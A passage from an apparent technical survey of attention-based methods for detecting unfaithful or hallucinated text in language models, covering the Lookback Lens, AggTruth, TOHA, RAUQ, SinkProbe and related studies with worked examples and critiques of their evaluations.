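They found a different set of heads for each type of question and concluded that the heads are specific to the task. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, revise that conclusion. They searched for the 80 most important heads for each of 19 relation types, and for the 80 most important for a mixture of all the types. On average, a single-relation set shared 33 heads with the mixed set, compared with about 6 by chance.

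Zheng and Shi also measured how much of the damage from the distracting sentence they could undo by switching off each set of heads. The damage is how far that sentence lowers the correct answer's logit relative to the distracting answer's, and a recovery of 1 undoes all of it. Recovery averaged 1.46 for the mixed set and 1.40 for the single-relation sets, so switching off these heads does more than cancel the distraction. Heads that the searches rarely selected recovered only 0.08, so most of the effect comes from a shared core of heads. All the answers were single tokens, and the results cover only prompts where the distraction had a clear effect.

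### Do the same parts matter in longer answers?

Most of this evidence comes from prompts of one or two sentences with one-word answers, and none of it comes from summaries. A model writing a summary has to select what to report, often rewords it, and can copy from its own earlier sentences. It is therefore uncertain whether the same heads determine the outcome in summaries, especially since rewording one question changed the results so much in GPT-2.

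Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, studied a more realistic case, in which models answer questions from retrieved text and may paraphrase it. They delete one context sentence at a time and measure how far the model's predictions for each token of its answer change. Their measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions with the sentence (P) and without it (Q):

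JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of p · log₂(p / m) over all tokens in the vocabulary, where p and m are a token's probabilities under P and M. The divergence is 0 if the sentence makes no difference and at most 1 bit for each token of the answer. If an article's closing sentence raises the probability of "Thursday" from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowers that of "Tuesday" from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence is 0.53 bits. Li and colleagues add up the divergences over the whole answer, and the answer depends most on the sentence with the highest total.

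They then delete that sentence and use the logit lens to compute the same divergence for each head and feed-forward layer. In Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, the heads that responded most were mainly in the later layers, which partly agrees with the needle tests. Middle and late feed-forward layers also responded strongly.

In one example, the context says that mosquitoes have "a pair of wings", and the model answers that a mosquito has two wings. No attention head can copy "two" from that sentence, because the word isn't there. The feed-forward outputs in the last layers made "two" much more likely. They may have converted "pair" into "two", or they may have supplied the number from what the model learned in training. A strong feed-forward contribution can therefore accompany a faithful answer, which is a problem for detectors such as ReDeEP that treat such a contribution as a sign of hallucination.

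The causal tests of these components give mixed results. Masking the ten highest-scoring heads changed the predictions by 2.23 on average, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads, but this difference of 0.70 is smaller than the spread among the random results, which was 0.76.

In another test, Li and colleagues reduced the output of the five highest-scoring heads and feed-forward layers in Qwen2-7B to about 70% whenever those components moved the prediction away from the final answer. On 200 HotpotQA questions, the share of responses that contradicted the correct answer even though the context contained the evidence fell from 13.4% to 8.2%, compared with 12.7% when they did the same to random components. The improvement is about ten answers. If it holds up in larger tests, some of the components that respond most strongly to the evidence also contribute to answers that contradict it.

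## How does the Lookback Lens detect unfaithful text from attention alone?

The Lookback Lens, a detector developed by Chuang and colleagues, records how each head divides its attention between the context and the text generated so far. A simple classifier then learns from labelled examples which patterns accompany unfaithful text. This takes less computation than switching off parts of a model to find the heads that carry the context, which requires many runs. Researchers still use the Lookback Lens as a baseline for newer attention-based detectors, although its main results come from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 Meta model.

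### The lookback ratio

Suppose the context has N tokens and the model has generated k tokens so far. For each head, Chuang and colleagues compute two averages and combine them into the lookback ratio (LR):

A(context) = (sum of the weights on the context tokens) / N
A(new) = (sum of the weights on the generated tokens) / k
LR = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

A ratio of 0.5 means that the average context token and the average generated token get the same weight. Here "context" covers everything before the response, which includes the system prompt and the question as well as the document (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, *AggTruth*, 2025).

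If 1,000 context tokens hold 0.6 of a head's attention and 50 generated tokens hold 0.4, the averages are 0.0006 and 0.008, and the ratio is 0.0006 / 0.0086, or about 0.07. The ratio changes with the length of either text, even if the head keeps giving 0.6 to the context and 0.4 to its own output:

| Context tokens | Generated tokens | Lookback ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.070 |
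| 1,000 | 200 | 0.231 |
| 4,000 | 50 | 0.018 |

If m is the attention mass on the context, the definition rearranges to

LR / (1 − LR) = (m / (1 − m)) × (k / N)

so for a fixed m the ratio rises as the response grows and falls as the context grows.

Averaging removes the effect of length for heads that attend evenly. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 context tokens and 50 generated ones puts 0.95 of its attention on the context. With 200 generated tokens, that share falls to 0.83, even though the head still attends evenly. The lookback ratio is 0.5 in both cases. For heads whose attention masses stay fixed, however, averaging makes the ratio depend on length.

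Heads with an attention sink can come close to the fixed case. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) found that the strongest sink is almost always in the prompt, and is typically the start-of-text marker. The lookback ratio counts weight on that marker as attention to the context, so a head can have a high ratio while putting almost no weight on the article.

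### From 1,024 ratios to one score

LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each generated token has 1,024 lookback ratios. To score a span of text, the Lookback Lens averages these lists over the span's tokens, which gives a single vector v of 1,024 numbers. Logistic regression then turns the vector into a probability:

P(faithful) = σ(w · v + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Training sets the bias b and the vector w, which contains one coefficient per head. A higher ratio in a head raises the predicted probability that the span is faithful if that head's coefficient is positive, and lowers it if the coefficient is negative.

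AT2, the attribution method described earlier, also learns a coefficient for each head, but from the effects of removing text. The Lookback Lens learns from spans labeled faithful or unfaithful, so its training doesn't test whether the output depended on the context.

The model also computes its attention weights at each step before it picks a token. When a model writes "Tuesday" in a summary of the Eiffel Tower article, its lookback ratios at that step are the same as if it had picked "Thursday". The choice can affect only the ratios at later steps. Matys and colleagues therefore suggest describing each token by the attention weights from the step after it. Averaging over a longer span includes some of those later steps, but when the span is a single word, the detector has only the ratios from just before the error.

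### The labelled examples

To get examples, Chuang and colleagues had the model summarize 1,000 CNN/Daily Mail articles and answer 2,655 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with three documents, with the answer always in the middle one. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each response with the source and a reference answer and listed any unsupported phrases. It labeled 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers as correct.

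They decided against using HaluEval, an existing dataset in which GPT-3.5 wrote the hallucinated examples and people annotated the faithful ones, because a classifier trained on it might learn to recognize who wrote a text instead of whether the text is faithful. They also argue that attention weights are more meaningful when the model generated the text itself.

The paper reports 97% agreement between GPT-4o and people, based on a pilot with 70 XSum summaries, not the CNN/Daily Mail summaries in the training data. Three raters per summary saw GPT-4o's verdict and marked it right or wrong. The majority agreed with the verdict on 68 of the 70 summaries and on 47 of 50 answers to questions (94%).

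Raters who see a verdict first may be inclined to accept it. Matys and colleagues also used GPT-4o for labelling. They had an expert annotate 75 samples and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.7. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. If half of the samples were faithful, a kappa of 0.7 would mean agreement on about 85% of all samples, which is good enough for training but well below 97%.

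### How well it detects errors

Chuang and colleagues tested two ways of dividing responses into spans. With marked spans, the detector gets the exact phrases that GPT-4o listed as unfaithful, and faithful stretches of text. With sliding windows, it gets every run of eight consecutive tokens, and a window counts as unfaithful if it overlaps any part of a listed phrase. Windows are the more realistic test, because nobody has marked the errors while a model is writing.

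The main alternative method feeds the model's hidden states, the vectors in the residual stream, into the same kind of classifier. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100. "Same task" scores come from two-fold validation, in which the classifier trains on half of the data and is tested on the other half.

| Detector | Trained on | Marked spans, same task | Marked spans, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
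|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | Questions | 91.2 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 66.1 |
| Lookback Lens | Summaries | 88.8 | 82.0 | 85.3 | 66.0 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | Questions | 91.4 | 83.6 | 97.3 | 57.7 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | Summaries | 83.3 | 84.7 | 95.2 | 58.8 |

Neither the Lookback Lens nor the hidden-state method is clearly better on marked spans from the task they weren't trained on. The Lookback Lens scores 1.7 points higher when trained on questions and 2.7 points lower when trained on summaries, and every figure comes from a single run. The differences are larger on windows, where the hidden-state method scores about 10 points higher on the training task but the Lookback Lens scores 7 to 8 points higher on the other task.

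Overfitting probably explains the reversal. A hidden state in this model has 4,096 numbers and carries information about topic and wording, so a classifier can learn features that are useful only for its training data. When Chuang and colleagues joined the hidden states of four layers into a vector of 16,384 numbers, the AUROC on windows from the other task was still only about 59.

An AUROC of 66 is modest. It means the detector rates an unfaithful window as more suspicious than a faithful one about two times in three. The drop from above 80 on marked spans suggests that much of the detector's success there depends on someone having already found where the errors begin and end. Chuang and colleagues also tested the 2023 version of Vectara's HHEM, which uses only the text. It scored 57.1 on windows from summaries and 61.8 on windows from answers, but eight-token fragments are an awkward input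 for a model that judges whether a source supports a statement.

Later tests found weaker transfer. Matys and colleagues applied the published classifiers, which were trained on summaries, to questions and got an AUROC of only 0.51. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) also reports that performance fell to chance on unfamiliar data.

### Could the detector be measuring position?

Faithful and unfaithful spans were marked differently. A faithful span is the text before the first error in a response, the text after the last error, or a whole response without errors. An unfaithful span is just the phrase that GPT-4o listed. Faithful spans are therefore likely to be longer, and many start at the first word of the response. Because lookback ratios depend on position, a classifier could use them to infer a span's position and length.

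In a similar setting, researchers have misread attention because they didn't account for position. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) studied image descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model. At most positions in the description, the model attended more to the image when it invented an object than when it named one that was really there. The average over all positions showed the opposite, because attention to the image declines as the description goes on and invented objects tend to come late.

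For example, suppose that real objects get an attention of 0.30 early in a description and 0.10 late, while invented ones get 0.32 and 0.12. If 80% of the real objects come early but only 20% of the invented ones do, the averages are 0.26 for real objects and 0.16 for invented ones. The averages alone would suggest that invented objects get less attention, even though they get slightly more both early and late.

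*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated responses tend to be longer than correct ones, and that simple length statistics often detect hallucinations as well as more sophisticated methods do.

This doesn't show that the Lookback Lens works mainly by measuring position. Its windows all have the same length, and its AUROC on windows from the same task is above 85, though those windows can differ in position. Comparing it with a detector that used only position and length would show how much the attention weights add, but Chuang and colleagues did not include that baseline.

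### Moving the detector to a larger model

Chuang and colleagues also applied the detector, without retraining it, to LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. The larger model has 1,600 heads, so its ratios do not fit a classifier that takes 1,024. They ran both models on text the 7B model had written and fitted a linear regression that predicts each of the 7B model's ratios from all 1,600 of the 13B model's. The regression needs paired ratios but no faithfulness labels. The 7B classifier then scores the predicted ratios.

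| Trained on → tested on | Marked spans, trained on 13B | Marked spans, trained on 7B | Windows, trained on 13B | Windows, trained on 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → summaries | 84.0 | 73.5 | 60.4 | 58.8 |
| Summaries → questions | 84.3 | 78.2 | 60.8 | 60.5 |
| Questions → other questions | 93.3 | 80.6 | 63.7 | 62.4 |

On marked spans, using the smaller model's classifier lowers the AUROC by 6 to 13 points but leaves it far above chance. On windows, the AUROC drops by less than 2 points, though even a detector trained on the 13B model reaches only 60 to 64.

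The two models belong to the same family, which probably makes their heads easier to match. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which comes from another company but also has 32 layers of 32 heads. Both models had wrongly included "Sunday" in a claim about a restaurant's opening hours. At that word, the correlation between their lookback ratios at matching layers and heads was 0.04. Across 104 shared hallucinated words, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

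The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads, along with their parts of the matrix that combines the heads' results, leaves the layer's output unchanged, so head 13 in one model has no particular reason to resemble head 13 in another. A coefficient learned for one model is therefore meaningless in a different one unless the heads are matched, and Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that even matching them recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

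### Heads that look back less

The simplest version of the attention hypothesis predicts positive coefficients, with a higher lookback ratio in any head making faithful text more likely. The trained classifier has many negative coefficients as well. To find out whether both kinds matter, Chuang and colleagues retrained the detector on small groups of heads, chosen by their coefficients in the full version. These are the results for marked spans from the other task:

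| Heads used | Questions → summaries | Summaries → questions |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| 100 with the largest coefficients of either sign | 82.8 | 81.1 |
| 100 most positive | 75.4 | 74.4 |
| 100 most negative | 74.4 | 73.0 |
| 10 with the largest coefficients of either sign | 71.2 | 79.2 |
| 10 most positive | 65.1 | 66.3 |
| 10 most negative | 59.5 | 66.4 |

At each size, the group of heads chosen without regard to sign does best. For the detector trained on summaries, ten such heads beat a hundred heads of one sign. The detector therefore needs heads of both signs, and summing attention to the context over all heads would lose much of the information it uses.

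No small part of the model accounts for the whole result either. Heads from layers 13 to 16 reached 81.2 and 78.2, and those from layers 17 to 20 did about as well. Heads from the first four layers reached only 69.6 and 64.0. Chuang and colleagues tested groups of at most 100 heads, about a tenth of the total. Using a related measure, Matys and colleagues often did at least as well with about half of the heads as with all of them.

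Chuang and colleagues conjecture that positive heads ground the output in the context, while negative heads keep it consistent with what the model has already written. Suppose a model writes in a summary that the tower will reopen on Thursday, three days after it closed. Some heads may need to attend to "Thursday" in the summary itself to get "three days" right, so a low lookback ratio in those heads would suggest that the text is faithful.

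More attention from the suppression heads found in GPT-2 makes the output less faithful. The negative heads in LLaMA-2 might also work this way, but nobody has shown that they do.

There is also a statistical explanation that requires no special role for the negative heads. In a regression with correlated inputs, a coefficient's sign can differ from the direction in which that input varies with the outcome. Matys and colleagues found that heads are strongly correlated with one another. Suppose that head A's ratio depends on both faithfulness and position, and head B's ratio only on position:

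| Span | Head A | Head B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, early | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Faithful, late | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Unfaithful, early | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unfaithful, late | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Head A alone ranks three of the four pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.75. Head B alone can't distinguish faithful from unfaithful spans, since its ratios are the same for both. Subtracting B from A removes the effect of position and separates the spans perfectly, so a classifier would give B a negative coefficient. That coefficient would not mean that a lower lookback ratio in head B makes the text more faithful.

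The direct evidence is mixed on whether some heads look back less in faithful text. In one answer that Chuang and colleagues plot, the ten most positive heads look back less during a hallucinated phrase, and the ten most negative heads look back slightly more, as their account predicts. Matys and colleagues compared each head's attention mass on the passage in faithful and unfaithful text from four models. On most datasets, most heads gave the passage significantly more attention when the text was faithful, and on some datasets almost all did. Heads that look back less in faithful text may therefore be rarer than the negative coefficients suggest. The difference could also reflect position in the response, since attention mass on the passage falls as a response grows.

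### Errors with no passage to neglect

The lookback ratio also predicts errors when the prompt contains no document. Binkowski and colleagues trained the Lookback Lens on four models from 2024, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and tested it on other examples from the same datasets. Its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.78 on SQuADv2, where the model answers from a passage, and between 0.81 and 0.87 on TriviaQA, where the model gets only a question.

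The datasets differ in other ways, and the labels mark whether each answer was correct, not whether it was faithful. Still, a wrong answer on TriviaQA cannot come from ignoring a supplied text, so the classifier must be detecting something else there, perhaps a change in attention when the model is uncertain about the answer. The same signal could explain part of the classifier's success on summaries.

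## What other patterns in attention separate faithful from unfaithful text?

The lookback ratio depends only on how much attention a head gives the context as a whole. A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the word "Thursday" has the same ratio as one that spreads 0.6 over the entire article. Other detectors use details that the ratio leaves out, such as how a head divides its attention within the context or how much attention a few tokens receive.

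Suppose a passage has four tokens and a head gives them 0.6 of its attention in total. It could divide that amount in several ways:

| Pattern | Weights | Sum | Entropy (bits) | High-frequency energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.6, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| Two neighbours | 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 1.57 | 0 |
| Two separate tokens | 0.3, 0, 0.3, 0 | 0.6 | 1.57 | 0.3 |
| Even | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.6 | 2.17 | 0 |

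All four patterns have the same sum. Entropy separates focused from spread-out attention, and high-frequency energy separates the two middle rows, which have the same entropy.

### Amount and spread on the passage

Matys and colleagues developed a detector called AggTruth, which turns each head's attention to the passage into a single number. They compare four formulas, where a_i is the weight on passage token i:

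- Sum: Σ a_i, the attention mass on the passage.
- Entropy: −Σ a_i log₂ a_i, which is higher when attention is more spread out.
- CosSim: the average cosine similarity between the head's weights and those of every other head in the layer.
- JS-Div: the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the head's weights and the layer's average weights.

Entropy and JS-Div include an extra entry for the attention that goes elsewhere, so that the weights sum to 1. All four formulas leave out the question and the system prompt, which the lookback ratio counts as context.

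CosSim and JS-Div test the idea that heads become more alike when a model has nothing clear to focus on. The data fit this idea, since on most datasets, most heads differed more from their layer's average in faithful text than in unfaithful text.

AggTruth needs labels for training, and Matys and colleagues trained its logistic regression on eight-token windows that GPT-4o had labelled. All their tests gave the model a passage. On Llama 2 7B, a Sum detector trained on Natural Questions scored an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, and one trained on CNN/Daily Mail scored 0.71 on XSum. A retrained Lookback Lens scored 0.75 and 0.70 on the same tests. The Sum detector was therefore no better on a new dataset from the same task, but it did better than Lookback Lens when the task changed.

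No formula was best for every model. JS-Div did best on Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 0.85 on HotpotQA and 0.72 on XSum, and Sum did best on Gemma 2 9B. Matys and colleagues recommend Sum as the default because it is fast and the most stable. They picked the best sets of heads by comparing test results, so the AggTruth figures are probably a little too high.

### Jumps between neighbouring tokens

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention*, treat a head's weights as a signal, like a sound wave, that rises and falls along the text. A filter removes the slow changes and keeps the fast ones. If z is the filtered signal, its high-frequency energy is

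ρ = ‖z‖ = √(Σ z_j²)

In the four-token example, a Fourier filter that keeps only the fastest frequency gives ρ = |a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄| / 2, shown in the last column of the table. The changes are between neighbouring tokens at a single generation step, not between one step and the next.

Their leading example is a Llama 2 answer that includes "December" although the passage never mentions that month. The attention behind that word has sharper peaks than the attention behind "rainy", which the passage supports. They describe such attention as fragmented and unstable. In a simplified model, they show that attention becomes more jagged when neighbouring tokens come from more different topics.

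High energy can also come from attention concentrated on one token. A head that puts all 0.6 on one token, as a retrieval head does when it copies "Thursday", also has an energy of 0.3. Doubling every weight doubles ρ, so the measure partly reflects the attention mass on the passage. The classifier can give a head a positive or negative coefficient, so it can use high energy as a sign of copying in one head and of error in another.

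The detector computes ρ twice for each head, once over the context and once over the generated text, and trains a logistic regression on labelled tokens. Qi and colleagues tested it on RAGTruth and on HalluRAG, another set of answers based on supplied text. The average AUROC over the three RAGTruth tasks and HalluRAG was:

| Model | Fourier filter | Lookback Lens | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
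| Llama 2 7B | 0.805 | 0.787 | 0.763 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.820 | 0.803 | 0.788 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.853 | 0.848 | 0.830 |

The filter and the entropy detector both use two numbers per head, so the filter's lead over the entropy detector does not come from having more features. The Lookback Lens uses only one, which may partly explain why it does worse than the filter. The filter's largest gain over the Lookback Lens was on summaries by Llama 2 13B, where it raised the AUROC from 0.670 to 0.736. The Lookback Lens was slightly better on Mistral's answers to questions.

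### Links between prompt and response

Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, measure how closely a response is attached to its prompt. Their detector, TOHA, works on one head at a time:

1. Treat every token as a point, and set the distance between two tokens to 1 minus the attention weight between them.
2. Set all distances within the prompt to zero, so that the prompt acts as a single point.
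3. Find the minimum spanning forest, the shortest set of links that connects every response token to the prompt, either directly or through other response tokens.
4. Divide the total length of the links by the number of response tokens.

A response that attends weakly to the prompt needs long links and gets a high score. Here is an example with made-up weights for two-word responses about the Eiffel Tower:

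| | "Reopens Thursday" | "Reopens Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|
| First word to closest prompt token | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Second word to closest prompt token | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Second word to first word | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| Shortest links | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |
| Score | 0.35 | 0.55 |

"Thursday" connects directly to the prompt, while "Tuesday" connects through the word before it. Only each word's strongest link to the prompt matters. If a head spreads 0.9 of a word's attention evenly over 90 passage tokens, the word is at a distance of 0.99 from each of them. TOHA therefore counts the word as almost detached from the prompt, even though most of its attention is on the passage.

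TOHA uses a small labelled set to find up to ten attention heads whose scores differ most between hallucinated and grounded responses. It then averages those heads' scores, without training a classifier. Bazarova and colleagues used 100 labelled examples in their main tests and found that 50 worked almost as well.

The tests covered five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, always with a supplied text. The AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.96 on two reading-comprehension datasets, CoQA and SQuAD, and between 0.65 and 0.76 on the RAGTruth questions. On summaries it was only 0.56 to 0.69. A label-free baseline based on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities scored 0.53 to 0.71 on the same summaries, so the graph added little there.

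The heads that TOHA selects are often among the model's 25 strongest copying heads, so Bazarova and colleagues also tried a version that needs no labels and uses the top four copying heads. On CoQA it scored 0.89 for Llama 2 7B and 0.77 for Mistral 7B, but on the RAGTruth questions it scored 0.62 and 0.66, slightly below the entropy baseline.

In the selected heads, hallucinated responses often attended strongly to the first token of the prompt. Copying heads tend to do this when they find nothing to copy, which fits the failures that Wu, Wang and colleagues saw in retrieval heads. This pattern is harder to reconcile with TOHA's formula, because strong attention to the first token makes a short link to the prompt and should lower the score. The pattern and the formula are compatible if these heads attend even more strongly to the copied words in grounded responses.

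In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) measure the attention graph's Forman-Ricci curvature, which can reveal bottlenecks in a network. They associate hallucination with tokens that attend too much to themselves and with diffuse attention to earlier tokens, especially in the last layer. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes HalluZig, which trains a classifier on how the graph's shape changes from layer to layer.

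### Attention combined with the model's uncertainty

A model's next-token probabilities already give some warning of errors. Two detectors use attention to improve that warning.

*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) looks at attention to the previous token. Asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, Llama 3.1 8B included a falcon in its answer instead of gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 weighted the previous token heavily through most of the answer, but that weight fell sharply at "falcon".

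Their method, RAUQ, needs no labels. In each middle layer, it selects the head with the highest average weight on the previous token. It then computes a confidence c_i for each generated token:

c_1 = p_1
c_i = α p_i + (1 − α) a_i c_{i−1}

where p_i is the token's probability, a_i the selected head's weight on the previous token, and α a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.2, the token's probability is 0.4 and the previous token's confidence is 0.8. If the head gives the previous token a weight of 0.6, the confidence is 0.46. If the weight is only 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.14. Doubt about one token also lowers the confidence of the next. Each layer's uncertainty is the average of −log c_i over the response, and RAUQ reports the highest value of any middle layer.

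Vazhentsev and colleagues report the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the quality of the remaining responses improves when the most uncertain ones are discarded. A PRR of 0 is chance level and 1 is the best possible. For Llama 3.1 8B, RAUQ averaged 0.413 over twelve datasets and 0.330 without the attention term, so combining attention with probability helps. Attention probably matters less in chat models, for which Vazhentsev and colleagues set α to 0.9 and replace the probability with a signal based on entropy.

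RAUQ measures attention to the previous token, not to the passage. When a head gives the previous token less weight, the freed weight could go to the passage, the first token or the question. A drop might therefore show that the model is uncertain without showing that it is neglecting the passage.

*INTRYGUE* (2026) was designed for answers based on retrieved text, where a model can be uncertain and still be right. It uses induction heads, copying heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and attend to what came after it. When these heads have a low SinkRate, meaning that they attend little to an attention sink, they are probably copying from the context. The detector then lowers its entropy score:

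score = next-token entropy, reduced where SinkRate is low

It makes this adjustment with a fixed function and trains no classifier on labelled errors. The adjustment matters most when entropy and SinkRate disagree. When entropy indicated a hallucination but SinkRate indicated a grounded answer, entropy was right in only 8.1% of cases for a Qwen model. Combining the two signals worked better than using either alone in the reported tests. This method is closer to the attention hypothesis than RAUQ is, because it depends on whether heads that copy from the context are doing so.

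### Concentration on a few tokens

Binkowski and colleagues ignore the boundary between prompt and response and measure how much attention individual tokens attract. The sink score of token i is the average weight that it receives from itself and from every later position:

s_i = (1 / n_i) Σ A_{u,i}, over all positions u from i to the end

where A_{u,i} is the weight that position u gives to token i and n_i is the number of positions in the sum. Their detector, SinkProbe, sorts the scores within each head and keeps the k highest, without recording which tokens they belong to. A logistic regression trained on labelled answers does the rest.

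Binkowski and colleagues compared SinkProbe with six other attention-based detectors on four models and seven datasets. SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 model-dataset pairs, but in 21 of those 23 it improved on the runner-up by less than 2%. They also tried nine values of k for each pair and reported the best result. The Lookback Lens has no such setting, and with margins this small, the choice of k could decide some of the comparisons.

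When Binkowski and colleagues penalized the trained classifier for using many scores, it kept only 1 to 4% of them, mostly from the middle and last layers. The tokens with the highest scores were mainly special markers, spaces and punctuation. In some of the layers that mattered most to the classifier, hallucinated and correct answers also differed more in the size of the heads' output. Binkowski and colleagues suggest that the relevant sinks, unlike typical ones, have unusually large value vectors and so affect the computation. They acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation.

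Sink scores also depend on text length. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens available at each position, the first token's score is 0.052 in a 100-token text and 0.007 in a 1,000-token text. Since hallucinated answers are often longer, the classifier could be relying on length for some heads.

Computing such scores takes extra work because FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention, never stores the full table of weights. *FlashAttention with Statistics* describes which statistics a program can collect during the normal computation and which need a second pass. In its tests, a separate small model reads the context and the finished answer. Adding attention statistics significantly improved the F1 score in 6 of 12 combinations of dataset and small model, and never significantly lowered it.

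### Do earlier detectors measure sinks indirectly?

Binkowski and colleagues argue that several older detectors work because they respond to attention sinks. For one of them, the connection is exact. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, had treated the attention map as a graph and used the largest eigenvalues of its Laplacian matrix

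L = D − A

where A is the attention matrix and D is a diagonal matrix containing the average weight that each token receives. The causal mask makes every entry of A above the diagonal zero, so L is triangular, and the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries. Each eigenvalue is therefore

λ_i = s_i − A_{i,i}

or the token's sink score minus its attention to itself. This is algebra, and it holds for any model and any text.

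It doesn't follow that the two detectors use the same information. In the "lift failed so" example, suppose that "failed" gives 0.7 of its attention to "lift" and 0.3 to itself:

| Token | Weights received | Sink score | Weight on itself | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lift | 1, 0.7, 0.665 | 0.79 | 1 | −0.21 |
| failed | 0.3, 0.245 | 0.27 | 0.3 | −0.03 |
| so | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

"lift" has the highest sink score and the lowest eigenvalue. The first token of any text can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1 and its eigenvalue cannot be above zero. A detector that keeps only the largest eigenvalues may therefore drop the first token, which is usually the strongest sink and at the top of SinkProbe's list.

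The connection with LLM-Check, a detector by Sriramanan and colleagues from 2024, is looser. For a layer with H heads and a text of T tokens, its attention score is

(1 / HT) Σ log A_{i,i}

summed over all heads and tokens. It needs no labels, and a lower score suggests hallucination. Strong sinks lower the score because they leave less weight for each token to give itself. But any other token that attracts attention has the same effect, including the word "Thursday" in an article. Bazarova and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.61 for LLM-Check in their main tests. In Binkowski and colleagues' tests it scored 0.64 to 0.77, and a classifier trained on the same quantity for each head scored 0.72 to 0.86.

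Binkowski and colleagues state that no algebraic relation exists for the Lookback Lens. A strong sink in the generated text lowers the lookback ratio, and one in the prompt raises it.

The argument about TOHA is that sinks create short links, which the spanning forest is likely to include. A sink in the prompt would then make the response look well attached to the prompt, and so faithful, even if the model ignored the passage. SinkProbe can treat the same sink as a sign that the response is unfaithful.

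These detectors also imply different accounts of what goes wrong. Binkowski and colleagues associate errors with attention concentrated on a few tokens, while Jalilifard and colleagues describe attention to earlier tokens as too diffuse. LLM-Check associates hallucination with too little attention from tokens to themselves, while Jalilifard and colleagues associate it with too much. Some of these accounts may be compatible, since a head can put most of its weight on a sink and spread the rest thinly over the article. Different heads and layers may also behave differently. Several detectors achieve similar scores, but that doesn't show that they all detect the same thing.

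### Which tests supply a passage?

Only tests with a source text bear directly on faithfulness to context.

| Detector | Labels | Tests with a source text | Tests without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggTruth | To train a classifier | Questions and summaries | None |
| Frequency-aware attention | To train a classifier | RAGTruth and HalluRAG | None |
| TOHA | 50 to 100, to choose heads | Questions and summaries | None |
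| RAUQ | None | Summaries, translation and CoQA | Mostly general knowledge and mathematics |
| SinkProbe | To train a classifier | At most SQuADv2 | General knowledge and mathematics |

SinkProbe's record of 23 out of 28 is therefore weak evidence about faithfulness. Binkowski and colleagues describe only SQuADv2 as reading comprehension, and it is doubtful that the models saw its passages. The paper's list of datasets marks the SQuADv2 subset as "nocontext", and the four models got 76 to 82% of their valid answers wrong. That is worse than their results on NQ-Open, which supplies no passage, and would be surprising if they had been given passages containing the answers.

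RAUQ's results on summaries are more relevant, because Vazhentsev and colleagues score each summary by its agreement with the source document. RAUQ was the best or second-best method for summaries on the four main base models. On two chat models, however, LLM-Check's simple score beat it, with a PRR of 0.321 against 0.196 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 0.230 against 0.150 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The summary figures also vary a lot between experiments. RAUQ's PRR for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on CNN/Daily Mail was 0.452 in one comparison and 0.157 in another.

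## Does it help to measure reliance on memory or to remove the context and compare?

Attention weights leave out what the feed-forward layers contribute, and they don't show whether an answer would change without the context. Some detectors therefore also measure how much the model draws on memory. Others compare the same answer's scores with and without the context. Both approaches detect unfaithful text better than chance, but their gains over simpler methods are often smaller than they look from the headline figures.

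### ReDeEP: a context score and a memory score

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, give every token of a response two scores. The context score uses copying heads. For each one, the detector

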